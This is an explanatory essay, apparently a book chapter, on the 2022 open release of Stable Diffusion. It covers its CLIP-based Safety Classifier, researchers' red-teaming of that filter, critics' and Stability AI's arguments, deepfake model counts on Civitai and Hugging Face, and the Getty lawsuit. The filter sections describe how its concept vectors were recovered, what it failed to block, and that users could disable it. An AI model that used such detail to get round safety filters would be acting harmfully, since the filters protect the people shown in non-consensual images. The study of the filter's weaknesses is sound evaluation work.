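The download included the Safety Classifier, which was on by default. The developers had not documented how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked this out from the source code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (October 2022).

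After the model generates a picture, CLIP's image encoder converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers. The program compares that vector with 17 fixed ones, each representing a forbidden concept. The developers had made these by putting words or phrases through CLIP's text encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a picture of a naked person should be close to the vector for "nudity". The measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

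cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the picture exceeds any of them, the program blacks it out. Three further vectors stand for "special care" concepts. When a picture is close to one of these, the program lowers the other thresholds and so blocks more.

The developers published the vectors but not the words behind them, telling Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers recovered the words by running a long list of sexual terms through the text encoder and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts described children. After publishing, the researchers learned that LAION had a plain list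 of the concepts in an obscure repository, which confirmed their results.

The classifier therefore did not check for violence. It let through pictures of people being killed, even children, because lowering the thresholds for sexual concepts does not stop violent pictures. It also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people. It blocked many straightforward requests for nudity, but some explicit pictures still got through. The researchers tried only selected prompts, so they can say what kinds of content the classifier missed but not how often it failed. They thought the classifier was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety requirements, and that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would have worked much better.

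The filter also came late. According to Rando and colleagues, it was added to CompVis' code three days before the public release, on 19 August. By then, researchers had had the weights for nine days, and the weights had reportedly leaked two days earlier. A staged release is partly meant to let a small group find problems before everyone else gets the model, but the researchers had only three days to test the filter.

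Stability AI said that users could easily adjust the classifier's settings, and Olson reported that they could remove it entirely. The classifier's stated purpose was to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user". This could keep users from seeing unwanted nudity, but it did little to protect people from users who wanted to generate nude images of them. CDM's writer considered the classifier "probably essential" to prevent really destructive images, but expected some artists to bypass it.

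### Which of the beta's controls survived

The classifier replaced the beta's blur filter. Testers on Discord could not change that filter, but people running the model at home controlled the whole program, including the classifier. The classifier also covered less than the server's rules, which had included violence.

Moderation and bans depended on hosting, so they did not apply to the downloaded model. Pictures that people made and kept on home computers would not be collected in a dataset like DiffusionDB. DreamStudio kept the advantages of a hosted service, but anyone who disliked its restrictions could now download the same model.

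Stability AI said it had used data from the beta to prepare a safe release, but did not specify what it had changed as a result. The classifier recognised nudity but not identity, so it could not block the misleading pictures of politicians that some testers had requested. It could help block sexual pictures of famous women, but only if the user left it on.

### Objections to the release

Some criticism came before the public release. On 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported controversy among AI specialists over the model, which lacked DALL·E 2's filters for public figures and toxic content. It also reported that just over a thousand researchers already had access.

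Olson tried the model herself and got pictures of the Palace of Westminster on fire, Tom Cruise in the rubble of a Ukrainian city, and Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, dancing awkwardly with a young woman. Most of the pictures of Johnson and Cruise looked fake, but she thought a few might fool gullible people. She conceded that Photoshop could produce a better forgery, but she worried that Stable Diffusion was free and required much less skill, because a user could keep generating pictures until one looked convincing. Her trial is good evidence that such pictures were easy to make, but not of how many people would believe them.

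The objection about sexual images applies even when everyone knows a picture is fake, because it may still humiliate the woman it shows. Beta testers' prompts and reports from 4chan gave critics evidence for this objection before the launch, although neither shows how common such images were. In September, US Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to White House officials urging them to address the release of unsafe models like Stable Diffusion. Government action could still influence later releases, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

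Willison, who was enthusiastic about the technology, worried instead about the artists and photographers whose pictures were in the training data. They had not consented, and the model threatened their livelihoods. He compared using it to eating meat, in that he respected people who refused but did not expect to refuse himself.

### The case for open release

Mostaque told Olson that he worried more about the public's lack of access to AI than about the harm his software could do. He did not want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control such models. Olson agreed that a few technology companies should not be the only gatekeepers. But she objected to calling the release democratic, because democracy needs governance and she saw little oversight of what people would do with the model.

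By 17 October, DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users and people had downloaded the open version over 200,000 times, according to company figures in a TechCrunch article that Smith cites. Downloads are an imprecise measure of users, since one copy can serve many people and one person can download several, but the figures suggest that most early users did not need the weights. A hosted service could have given them access while keeping the filters and bans. It would not have met Mostaque's objection to central control, because Stability AI would have controlled access. The plug-ins and interfaces that Willison admired also owed much to programmers' freedom to change the software without permission.

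Defenders of open release also argued that outsiders could study the model and improve its safeguards. Rando and colleagues found the gap in the Safety Classifier within two months, reported it to the developers and published a tool for testing the filter on any picture. They could not have examined OpenAI's filters in the same way, because the company had not published the details. But the developers had made the work harder by hiding the concepts, and when someone asked about them on GitHub, they did not point to LAION's list. Even a better filter would have reached only people who chose to install it.

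Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 in November 2022, but people kept using the older models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that v1.5, an unofficial October 2022 successor to v1.4, still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face in early 2025. The maker of a downloadable model can't retire it when a safer one is ready, as a hosted service can, and has to persuade users to switch.

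Mostaque's other defence was that fake images were coming anyway. He said people would learn that anyone could make one on a phone in a second, and would stop treating pictures as proof. He was probably right that other models would have followed, and Olson thought so too. But Google was holding back its own model, Imagen, because of the risk of misuse, so it is much less clear that an equally capable model would have been freely available that August. Greater scepticism might protect viewers from deception, but it would do little for the people shown in fake sexual images and could make genuine photographs easier to dismiss.

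### Deepfake models since the launch

Hawkins and colleagues provide the best figures on how people later used downloadable image models. They counted models that users had trained further to depict a particular person, not deepfake pictures, which people can make and keep in private.

They first collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Together, the models had nearly 15 million downloads. Some of the subjects were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy". The explicit tags "nude" and "nsfw" were rare, but Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags.

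The researchers then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of models from Black Forest Labs, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded models and read the names and descriptions of the rest to decide which were meant to depict real people. They identified 810 Stable Diffusion variants (7.3%) and 1,271 Flux variants (29%). (The paper gives the total as 2,083, but the two counts add up to 2,081.) About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. That figure covers only these models, because the researchers did not label all 34,439 Celebrity models by hand.

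Most of the Celebrity models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Online guides said that 20 pictures of a person, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory were enough to train one. This kind of training also limits what better original data could have achieved in 2022. If the developers had removed every nude from the data, users could have trained the model on such pictures later, although that would have taken more effort than typing a prompt.

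The study cannot establish how much the August 2022 release contributed to these numbers. Civitai opened in November 2022, so there are no uploads from before the release to compare. The Celebrity count covers all kinds of models, and the Stable Diffusion group includes versions that came out long after v1.4. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. Training methods also improved in the meantime, and nobody knows which other models people would have used if CompVis had kept its weights private.

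The counts could also be too high or too low. Uploaders choose their own tags, some models may appear on both sites, and the researchers could not see models kept or traded privately. For ethical reasons they generated no pictures, so they could not check how realistic or sexual the results were. The counts do establish that thousands of people's likenesses were available as ready-made models, and that Stable Diffusion was one of the main families people used to make them.

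### Who was responsible in law

Stability AI's licence summary made users responsible for what they did with the model. Getty's lawsuit tried to hold the company itself responsible for trade mark and copyright infringement. Stable Diffusion sometimes drew distorted versions of Getty's watermark because its training data had included watermarked pictures. Stability AI argued that any such picture resulted from what a user had done. Mondaq reports that Smith disagreed and held the company responsible because it had ultimate control over the training data. But she found only "extremely limited, historic" trade mark infringement, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

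For the first version of the model, this applied only to copies that Stability AI itself had provided. The company accepted that it had offered v1.4 through DreamStudio and v1.x through an interface for other companies' software, but denied publishing the weights on CompVis' pages. In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Smith agreed, and found that Stability AI was not directly liable for the infringements Getty alleged from that release.

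Getty had pointed out that Stability AI admitted it had "launched" the model, had raised money for it and had sent the public to the download pages. Smith answered that a link merely told people where to find the files. The pages belonged to CompVis, the licence named Rombach and Esser, and Rombach was not yet a Stability AI employee. She also cited a September 2022 Verge article in which Mostaque said that a research institute was releasing the model.

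The finding concerns only direct liability. Under English law, a company is not directly liable for this kind of infringement merely because it paid for, assisted or commissioned someone else's act. Doing so can sometimes make it jointly liable, but Getty had expressly chosen not to argue that. Smith also had to rely almost entirely on documents, because nobody who had taken part in the release testified about it. She did not decide who was morally responsible, or whether Stability AI could have delayed the launch.

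Getty raised pornography in its claim only as something that might damage the reputation of its trade marks. The case did not concern deepfakes, and a person whose likeness was used in a sexual image would have to bring a different claim under different law.

Smith rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim because the model does not store the pictures used to train it and so, in her view, is not an "infringing copy" of them. She let Getty challenge that interpretation in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* decision on permission to appeal, because no court had considered it before in relation to an AI model. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal the trade mark finding, so the company would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Pinsent Masons reported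 that Getty's appeal had reached that court by November 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so a victory for Getty would not in itself make Stability AI liable for the downloads from CompVis' pages.
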